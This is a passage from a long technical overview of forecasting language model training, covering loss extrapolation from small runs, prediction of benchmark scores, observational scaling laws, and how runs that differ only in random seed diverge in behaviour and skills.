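Neither N nor D appears on the right-hand side, so the curve is the same for every size. With Hoffmann's exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the part of the loss above the floor should be 1.26 times its final value a quarter of the way through the run. This version ignores the learning rate schedule. The schedule changes the curve's shape, but it should do so in the same way for every run that follows the same relative schedule.

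With a decaying learning rate, curves from models of different sizes matched more closely than this argument suggests, differing by less than the curves of one model trained with different seeds. Qiu and colleagues explain that random fluctuations late in a run affect both the last stretch of the curve and the final loss, so dividing by the final loss removes much of the fluctuation.

Suppose an engineer expects a final loss of 2.00 and a floor of 1.70. After a quarter of the run, the loss should be about 1.70 + 0.30 × 1.26 = 2.08. If it is 2.12, the rescaled value is 1.40 instead of 1.26, which would be a clear warning if the small runs agreed with one another to within about 1%.

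The final loss isn't known during the run, so the curve has to be rescaled using a forecast, and a mismatch with the other curves could come from a fault in the run or an error in the forecast. The shape of the curve helps to tell which. A wrong forecast multiplies the whole rescaled curve by a constant, while a fault that starts partway through the run makes the curve diverge from the others at that point. Qiu and colleagues found that the curves also fail to match when hyperparameters are not scaled properly with model size, so the comparison is a useful check on hyperparameter transfer.

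A planned change in data or passage length will also break the match. In a run like Marin's largest, the engineer would have to start a new comparison after each change, using small runs that went through the same change.

### Where extrapolation fails

Forecasts from very small models are the easiest to get wrong. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers remove the larger runs from its fits for mid-training, a later stage in which a model trains on a more selective data mix. The forecasts for 10²¹ and 10²² operations get worse when all runs above 2 × 10²⁰ are removed, and the fit collapses at still lower cutoffs. In the invented example, if a forecaster used a run at 10¹⁹ to choose between floors of 1.7 and 1.8, a result 0.02 too high would move the estimate from 1.7 to 1.8.

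A scaling law also applies only to the recipe it was fitted to. Hall estimates that Marin's 129-billion-parameter model used compute 6.7 times more efficiently than the dense Delphi recipe, in which every parameter is active for every token. In the invented example, 6.7 times more compute would lower a loss of 2.26 by 0.14, or about 6%. Applying the Delphi law to the new architecture would have produced an error about thirty times larger than Delphi's 0.2%. Marin avoided this error by fitting a new law.

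Small runs may also lead engineers to choose the wrong recipe. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements whose benefit grows with compute. In his example, which uses invented numbers, mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. An engineer who compared the two only at the smaller budget might decide against the change. Some changes that help at large scale even do harm at small scale. The remedy is to compare the two recipes' fitted curves over several budgets, though this will still miss an advantage that appears only above the largest budget tested.

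The data matter in the same way, since some text is easier to predict. Dial warns against comparing the training losses of Snowball and the 129-billion-parameter model, because Snowball's data contained more code, which lowers the loss. Using a fixed set of test texts such as Paloma avoids that problem, but the training data still affect what the model learns.

Fitted curves also leave out faults. Before the launch, Marin's engineers found that a numerical error made the size of the output layer's weights collapse in about one run in ten, roughly once every 10,000 steps. They also tried raising the learning rate of the embedding layer in a small model. At the original rate, the largest spike in that layer's gradient was about 6 times the median. It was about 60 times the median at 1.2 times the original rate, and about 700 times at 1.4 times the rate. The original rate had looked fine but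 was close to unstable, so the engineers changed the optimiser for that layer.

A ladder of small models may be most valuable for finding problems such as abnormal gradients. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report on Marin's 535-billion-parameter run, says that the four small models showed this problem. In response, Marin added a penalty that keeps the network's raw output scores from growing too large.

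A learned forecaster can give some warning when a new run is far from its data. Li and Liu used the network's internal representation to measure how different each new run was from the runs in TabPFN's records. Forecast errors tended to be larger for more distant runs, with rank correlations of about 0.4. The correlation is too weak to identify which forecasts are wrong, but a forecaster could use the distance to decide when to widen the interval.

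### The missing theory of exponents

No theory yet derives the exponent α across realistic settings. A theory that did, and that also predicted when α changes, would make it easier to know when to trust an extrapolation.

One approach, which Hutter developed in 2021 and Michaud and colleagues in 2023, derives a power law in the loss from a power law in how often patterns occur in the data. Suppose the k-th most common pattern accounts for a share of the loss proportional to k^(−1−s), and the network learns the most common patterns first. Once it has learned n of them, the shares of the rest add up to a loss proportional to n^(−s). With s = 0.5, learning a hundred times as many patterns cuts the remaining loss to a tenth.

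Sharma and Kaplan proposed a different explanation in 2020. They treat the network as dividing the space of inputs into regions and approximating the target in each one. If the data effectively vary in d dimensions, the exponent for model size should be about 4/d, so loss falls more slowly with model size when d is larger.

Both arguments explain why a power law is plausible, but both depend on a quantity that is no easier to measure than α itself. Nobody can list the patterns in ordinary text with their frequencies, and estimates of the text's effective dimension are rough. So forecasters have to fit α to small runs, assume that it stays the same, and measure it again for a new optimiser or architecture.

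### The compute spent on forecasting

Marin describes the Delphi forecast as using 300 times less compute than the final run, which matches the ratio of the final run's compute to the largest single budget in the fit (10²³ divided by 3 × 10²⁰ is 333). The whole fit used more compute than one run at that budget, because it drew on 81 runs and finding the best model size at each budget takes several. Ten runs at the largest budget would use 3% of the final run's compute. Delphi also used a separate sweep of 3,737 runs to tune the optimiser, although a laboratory would want much of that tuning even without a forecast.

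| Forecast | Runs it needs first | Compute, as a share of the target run |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi's largest run | 81 small runs | 0.3% for each run at the top budget |
| Marin's law for the 535-billion-parameter run | Four small runs | About 1% in total |
| Li and Liu's forecast for the same run | The same four, and the start of the run | About 5% |
| Zhao and colleagues' test | The first fifth of the run | 20% |

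The 535-billion-parameter run used about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, according to the estimate in Huxiu's report. The 3.84% of the run that Li and Liu observed therefore took about 10²³ operations, about the same as Delphi's largest run. Observing it required no extra training compute, because the run was going ahead anyway, but their forecast came too late to help decide whether to launch the run.

Forecasts made partway through training help researchers decide which runs to continue. In Zhao and colleagues' pretraining sweeps, continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would have the lowest final loss led to a loss very close to the best in the sweep. This used at least a third less training budget than continuing the runs that had the lowest loss at that point.

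The calculations themselves take almost no compute. TabPFN answered 1,905 questions about final losses in 1.8 seconds on one processor, and Li and Liu estimate that fine-tuning NCPL for the same task takes between 7 and 24 processor-hours. But TabPFN drew on the records of 3,225 earlier training runs. Nearly all the compute goes into the runs that supply the data, and a laboratory that keeps good records has to do these runs only once.

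Even 1% of the compute for a run as large as Marin's is a lot, about a quarter of what Delphi's largest run used. A ladder of that size still saves compute on average if it lowers the chance of wasting the whole run by more than one percentage point.

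## Predicting benchmark scores and skills

A laboratory can forecast a planned model's loss to within 1% without knowing whether the model will be able to solve school maths problems. Few of the tokens used to compute the loss involve mathematics. Benchmarks test such skills directly. GSM8K contains school-level word problems with numerical answers, HumanEval contains short programming tasks, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

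A forecaster can predict the loss and convert it into a benchmark score, extrapolate the scores of smaller models, or infer the score from other tests that have been run on many existing models. A score can change very unevenly even when the loss curve is smooth, which complicates all three methods.

### Why scores can jump

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and one wrong step spoils the answer.

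| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting the answer right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Scores on a benchmark that gives credit only for the final answer would stay near zero at first and then rise rapidly, even if the same models would improve steadily on a benchmark that counted correct steps.

Multiple-choice tests have a threshold of a different kind, because the score depends on which option the model gives the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and each wrong answer 0.01, so it gets the question right. After more training, it gives the right answer 0.10 but one wrong answer 0.15. It now gets the question wrong, although its loss on the right answer has fallen from 3.9 to 2.3. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of the few listed wrong answers change.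 *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* identifies this as a major obstacle, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described many skills on which small models scored near chance but larger ones did better, and called them emergent abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing metrics. Even if they are right, someone who needs to know how many final answers will be correct still has to convert a smoother metric into that score.

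### Through the loss

Marin's *About Delphi* describes a two-step forecast of this kind for MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K:

1. Extrapolate a smooth metric from compute. For multiple-choice questions, this is the log-probability of the choices. For written answers, it is the number of bits per byte that the model needs to encode a text.
2. Convert the smooth metric into a score with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1.

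Marin fitted the sigmoid to other developers' models. Delphi's own models scored close to chance below about 10²¹ operations, so their scores could not show where the curve starts to rise. The forecast therefore assumes that the smooth metric relates to accuracy in the same way for Delphi as for models trained on other data. Marin's model card gives an error for the loss forecast but not for the score forecast.

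A small error in the first step can grow in the second. Suppose a score rises from 10% to 90% as the smooth metric falls from 0.70 to 0.50. An error of 0.01 would look excellent in a loss forecast, but near the middle of this curve it changes the predicted score by about 5.5 points.

How well loss predicts benchmark scores also depends on the text it is measured on. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports low errors in predicting scores on 14 benchmarks from losses, but an accurate fit required losses on more than 200 validation sets.

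### Directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the intermediate step. For models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they use

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the score, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the score so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. They estimate the chance level by training ten tiny models.

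On a test with four options per question, chance is 25%, so a score of 40% rescales to Q = 0.2 and a score of 55% to Q = 0.4. Between these scores, −ln Q falls from 1.61 to 0.92. If that improvement took ten times more compute, the next tenfold increase should multiply −ln Q by the same factor, 0.57, and bring it to 0.52. The rescaled score would then be 0.59, and the real score about 70%.

Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula on twelve benchmarks with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two-step methods had errors of 4.4 to 4.7. A more flexible direct formula fitted the smaller runs better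 than the simple one but predicted the larger runs slightly worse, so a close fit is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

These are short extrapolations compared with Delphi's factor of 300. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because scores that low are too noisy. The method can't predict a skill that no small model has yet, and its predictions depend on the training data. When the researchers trained models only on C4, a collection of web text, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

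### Giving small models hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information from models that score near zero. They make the benchmark easier by a controllable amount, for example by showing the model the first part of a worked solution. The hint level H runs from 0, the original benchmark, to 1, the whole solution. Scores rise smoothly with H, and a larger hint acts much like a larger model. One formula can therefore cover both:

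score = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is now the base-10 logarithm of compute, F is a floor, and L and A are the sigmoid's lower and upper limits. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 4, showing the model half the solution would help as much as ten times more compute. After fitting the formula at all hint levels, the forecaster sets H to 0 to predict a larger model's score without hints.

The weaker Delphi models could make little use of partial solutions. Those trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored at most 12% on GSM8K even when the prompt contained the whole solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore used a stronger hint, in which a second model that has the solution influences the choice of each token. Using Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the 10²³ model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models gave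 a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

Across GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, an ordinary fit to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

The method needs a correct worked solution to every problem. It also needed several seeds for each model size. With only the original seed at each Delphi budget, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. All the tests used models whose scores were already available.

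### Observational scaling laws

Few researchers can afford to train a ladder of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 models that other people had already trained. Compute alone is a poor guide across such a mixed collection, because some developers get much more out of the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues assume that every model has a short list of underlying capabilities, S, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into S:

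B ≈ γ · S

S ≈ θ log C + ν

Y ≈ h · σ(β · S + α)

B is a model's score on a standard benchmark, and each benchmark has its own weights γ. Each model family, such as Llama 2, has its own constants θ and ν. Y is the score on the skill to be forecast, and h is the highest score the curve can reach, usually 1. The constants in the last equation are the same for every family, so one fit can use data from all the models.

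To measure S, Ruan and colleagues used the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They applied principal component analysis, a method for identifying the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three components explained about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80%. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

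As an invented example with one component and h = 1, suppose models with S = 1 score 5% on a new skill and models with S = 2 score 15%. The inverse of the sigmoid, ln(Y/(1 − Y)), turns these scores into −2.94 and −1.73, a rise of 1.21 per unit of S. At that rate, the value should reach 0.69 at S = 4, which corresponds to a score of 66%. The forecast is the same for a model family that reaches S = 4 at 10²⁴ operations and a more efficient one that reaches it at 10²³. If the models with S = 2 had scored 12%, the forecast would have been only 48%.

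#### The held-out tests

Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to 47 weaker models, trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, they removed GSM8K from the standard benchmarks and lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original value, because too many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect.

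The law predicted the rise on all four tasks much more accurately than compute did. With so many models, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves, which are easy to mistake for discontinuities when only five models are spread over several orders of magnitude.

They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B. The formulas still predicted the newer models' scores well. In another test, scores from models weaker than GPT-3.5 were enough to predict GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Programming skill had a large weight in both predictions. This test is less convincing than the one on emergent tasks because it held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

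An observational law can't forecast a run that hasn't started, because it requires the new model's S. The forecaster must first predict S from compute, using earlier models in the same family, so errors compound again. The law is most useful for predicting an expensive test from easy ones once a model exists, or for estimating how much a technique will help stronger models. For the second use, Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47.

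### Where skill forecasts fail

The benchmarks in these successful tests may not be typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

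The 39% figure depends on a strict definition of "predictable", which requires results to fall close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Sudden improvements count as unpredictable even if they follow a sigmoid, as the emergent tasks in Ruan and colleagues' study did. A better formula might predict performance on those tasks, but not on tasks with no trend.

Changing the validation data could also reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two corpora, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed better when it was measured on computer code. A likely explanation is that models trained on web text with little code have a high loss on code, which makes their reading skills look strong for that loss.

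Details of the test also matter. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used more answer choices and different models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster could easily have mistaken this for evidence that scale does not help.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied tasks that require a model to write out its answer. They used Pythia checkpoints covering five orders of magnitude of compute, and measured the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. This chance depends heavily on k. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

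Predicting the largest model's results on GSM8K from compute required at least one smaller model within about two orders of magnitude of its compute. For 10,000 attempts, the limit was about one and a half orders of magnitude. Beyond these limits, the fitted constants were unreliable. By that standard, Delphi's 300-fold gap, about 2.5 orders of magnitude, is too wide for a plain compute law. A law based on the probability of a correct reference solution had stable constants over about five orders of magnitude, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall.

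The fit also implied that the success rate for a single attempt would level off at about 14% however much compute a model used. Delphi's 25.9% shows that this limit does not apply to other training recipes.

### Better data for the forecast

Some of these failures come from comparing models trained on different data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their pretraining data are the same, even when their size, architecture, hyperparameters or tokenizer differ. An engineer choosing between two architectures can then expect the one with lower loss to have better skills. But the engineer can't use this result to predict the score at a loss no model has reached yet, or to choose between datasets.

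Averaging the loss also loses information, because two models can have the same average while being good at different tokens. Hu, Pan and colleagues (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, 2026) trained a small network to forecast a model's scores from its past scores and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Using the first 20% of a run, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points. A logistic law that converts loss to score had an average error of 3.56 points, even when given the true future loss. The network's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true scores, and its forecasts correctly identified the better of two model configurations 76.6% of the time.

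Results on ten standard benchmarks show where the improvement comes from. The last column averages the errors that Hu and colleagues report for each.

| Forecaster | Information about the run | Average error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic law | True future loss | 3.6 |
| Neural network | Earlier scores and average token probability | 2.8 |
| Neural network | Earlier scores only | 2.1 |
| Neural network | Earlier scores and individual token probabilities | 1.8 |

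Most of the gain over the logistic law came from using the run's own earlier scores. Using the individual tokens added a further 0.3 points, while adding an average made the network worse. The network did well on model families it had not seen in training, where the logistic law's error was about four times as large as on familiar runs. But like the forecasters that Zhao and colleagues tested, it needs data from the first fifth of a run.

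A good solution written by an expert is another source of detail. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses measures such as how highly a model ranks each token of the solution, with some tokens weighted more than others. According to Patel, ranking models by these measures gave a correlation of 0.81 with their true ranking on reasoning benchmarks not used in the fit, compared with 0.36 for ranking them by loss.

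### What the best models can reach

The models people use have usually been through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions or reason at length and can change their scores a great deal. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore ask what score a model can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Using data from thousands of public models, they fit a sigmoid curve that 98% of models should score below. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve is at 83% for following instructions and 54% for a set of hard maths problems.

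They fitted the boundary to models from one period, usually three months, and tested it on models from the next period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of 98%. They tested only amounts of compute that both periods covered, so this is evidence that the boundary lasts for a few months, but not that it extends to larger models. The boundary also can't predict the score of a particular run, which may be far below it.

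On the maths problems, newer models kept exceeding the boundary. In a separate analysis by model size and date, Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate that the attainable maths score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their collection. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the attainable score rose only from 15% to 52%. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁴ operations. For that amount of compute, the boundary based on compute alone gives a maths score of 54%, so a forecaster who relied on it would have badly underestimated later models.

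### Trends across model generations

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a trend over several years, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. These include older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU and newer tests of software work and expert knowledge. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was above this trend, with a score of 174. The previous record was 169, and a five-point gain would have taken about four months at the earlier rate.

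One model above the trend line does not establish a new rate of progress. But the date in such a trend is a proxy for compute, data, algorithms and post-training together, and extrapolating it assumes that their combined effect will continue at the same pace. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecast of the length of software task that the best AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In mid-January 2026, the longest reported length was just under five hours, and the forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, the forecaster considered 24 hours clearly too low.

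Forecasts for agents also depend on the software around the model and on how much computation the model can use to answer. Apollo Research compared six ways of forecasting agent scores, including two-step methods that predict a measure of general capability from the release date and then convert it into a score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the forecast for early 2026 was 55% with a simple agent and 85% based on the best published results. This 30-point gap is far larger than the differences in error between most of the fitting methods.

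### Checking a claimed forecast

Like any forecast of a run, a claim that the next model will have a certain skill should come with a margin of error and beat a simple baseline, such as the recent trend in scores. Someone presented with such a claim can also ask for the following:

- **The exact test.** This includes the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring rule. A forecast for one attempt with no tools does not apply to an agent that may try a hundred times.
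- **The scores of the models in the fit.** If they are all near chance, an ordinary curve is almost unconstrained, and the forecast needs some other source of information, such as hints or other models.
- **The distance to the target.** This should be in multiples of compute from the largest model in the fit. Past success over a factor of seven is little evidence for a factor of a thousand.
- **What changes between the small models and the target.** New pretraining data or post-training can invalidate the fit, and a forecast that converts loss into a score should also name the validation text.
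- **All the tasks the forecaster tried.** Eighteen good predictions mean much less if there were 28 failures that nobody mentioned.
- **An allowance for the number of questions.** On a test with 128 problems, a model that can solve half of such problems will typically score about 4 points above or below 50% by chance alone, and training the same model again with another seed can move the score further.

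## Measuring what differs between runs with the same loss

Two runs that differ only in their random seed usually end with almost the same loss, but they can behave very differently on inputs unlike the training data. To find out how much the training setup leaves open, a forecaster can repeat the run:

1. Train the same network several times with the same data and settings, changing only the seed.
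2. Check that the finished networks score about the same on a standard test, whose examples come from the same source as the training data.
3. Test them on inputs for which the rules they might have learned give different answers.
4. Compare the spread of scores with the spread that chance alone would produce.

If the behaviour varies little between runs, the setup largely determines it, and a result from one run should hold in others. If it varies a lot, a forecaster can at best give a probability before training.

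### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. McCoy and colleagues then tried pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would give 50%. A model that scores 0% behaves as if a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words, a shortcut that often works on ordinary examples.

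The models disagreed this much on only one of the six main categories of test sentences. A forecaster who tested only the other five would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the models that used syntax and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss. Basins are regions of low loss separated by higher loss, so further training with small steps is unlikely to move a model from one to another.

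### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a flaw in the data that misleads every run in the same way. Repeating the run reveals underspecification, because the models differ, but not a flaw they all share.

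They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on far more images. The table gives the average accuracy across copies, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
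| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test, and standard test accuracy did little to predict which copies would do best on the pixelated images. BiT was much more accurate on all the tests, but its copies still varied about 20 times as much on images with altered contrast as on ordinary ones. More pretraining data therefore improved average accuracy but did not remove the uncertainty about an individual run.

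The same thing happened with a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies performed about equally well on images from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on images from a camera absent from the training data. The evidence from a skin-condition classifier was weaker. Its accuracy varied across copies for some skin types, but chance could explain most of this variation. Only one of the four skin types D'Amour and colleagues examined showed signs of a systematic difference.

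### How much of the spread is noise

Part of the spread comes from the limited number of test questions. A simple check is to split the test in two. If some runs really are better, those that do well on one half should also do well on the other.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same language task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar questions was only 0.21. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08. The ratio of their squares is the share of the variance that reflects real differences between runs, about 7% for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one.

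The 15% of the smaller model's seeds with the best validation scores beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set, so picking the best seed would have been almost pointless. The choice of seed did matter for the larger model.

### Skills that only some seeds learn

Benchmark scores sometimes jump as models grow, and the usual explanations are a real threshold in size or an all-or-nothing scoring rule. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) adds a third explanation, which is that near the size where a skill appears, models learn it with only some random seeds.

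One study trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the scores formed a low cluster and a high cluster, with few models in between. The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually as the models grew. Someone who trained only one model per size could still have seen a sudden jump if one run landed in the low cluster and the run at the next size landed in the high one.

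Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and the chance of success rises from 20% to 40% to 60% over three model sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 22% to 39% to 56%, but hardly any individual run scores close to it. So a forecaster should predict the chance of success and the score of a successful run separately.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The scoring rule alone therefore does not explain them. There was also a real size threshold. Highly successful runs appeared only once the network had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads (parallel attention units) per layer. But most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this threshold.

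To save compute, the experiments on larger models replaced the top layers of a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with random weights and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into a group that scored near 0%, because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and a group that scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored about 25% or higher. Loss on the training text had a single peak across seeds and did not reveal the split. Every copy inherited most of its weights from the same pretraining run, so these results may understate or distort the variation between complete runs.

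Complete runs are available for Pythia. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model is given the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and must continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this, and those that did learned it at very different times. All ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

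The probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. At the jump, several attention heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on particular earlier tokens. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads into the checkpoint just before the jump, and this recovered most of the missing performance. Evidently, the model could already use the right information at that checkpoint and lacked only a way to find it. The main tests used a single prompt each, so the exact timings are weak evidence about broad skills such as arithmetic.

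### Reading the learned rule from attention

If training can produce either of two rules, a forecaster would like to identify which one a network has learned before testing it on inputs where the rules disagree. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network's internal activity reveals this.

In one experiment, researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string labelled true had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like "(())". Every string labelled false met neither condition. A network could therefore classify them all correctly by counting brackets or by checking nesting. The string "))((" separates the two rules, because the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

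All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On the separating strings, 66 of them followed the counting rule without exception, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and many others were in between. Another 18 classified these strings only by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They did not use that rule on the training data, where it fails on half of the false strings. Depth and weight decay strongly affected the outcome, but changing the seed alone could move a network's score on the separating strings by more than 90 points.

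Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that, on ordinary strings, distinguished the positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Among the networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule, and 68% of those that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

To see how well this works as a forecast, they fitted several predictors on some networks and tested them on others. A predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

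| Information used | Random held-out networks | Networks with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When the forecaster had already seen networks with the same settings, the settings alone gave the best forecast. For new combinations of depth and weight decay, the settings were useless, but evidence from inside the networks still had some value. In a second experiment, 79 language models learned to turn statements into questions. They shared one configuration and differed essentially only in seed, so the settings could not distinguish them. A forecast based on a similar attention pattern scored 0.76.

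The heads that predicted a behaviour did not always cause it. In the bracket networks, one common type of head predicted the nesting rule, yet these networks followed the rule more closely when Li and colleagues forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly. A forecaster can use such a correlation without understanding it, but has little reason to expect it to hold for a different architecture. The method also required hundreds of trained networks and a list of the candidate rules, neither of which exists for a frontier language model.

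### Jumps hidden in a smooth curve

Averaging can hide important events within a single run as well as differences between runs. If thousands of small skills each appear suddenly but at different times, the average loss can still fall smoothly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed a way to find these jumps without knowing in advance what the skills are.

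Plotting the loss for each example separately is an obvious first step, but one example may need several skills. They therefore also split each change in an example's loss by direction in the space of weights. For a direction b, the contribution of one training interval to the loss on example x is approximately

(b · ∇L(x)) × (b · Δθ)

where Δθ is the change in the weights over the interval. The first factor measures how steeply the example's loss rises in that direction, and the second how far the weights moved. The full method adds a correction for curvature. If movement in one direction lowers the loss on an example by 0.30 and movement in another raises it by 0.28, the loss itself falls by only 0.02, and a large change goes unnoticed. The method then groups examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

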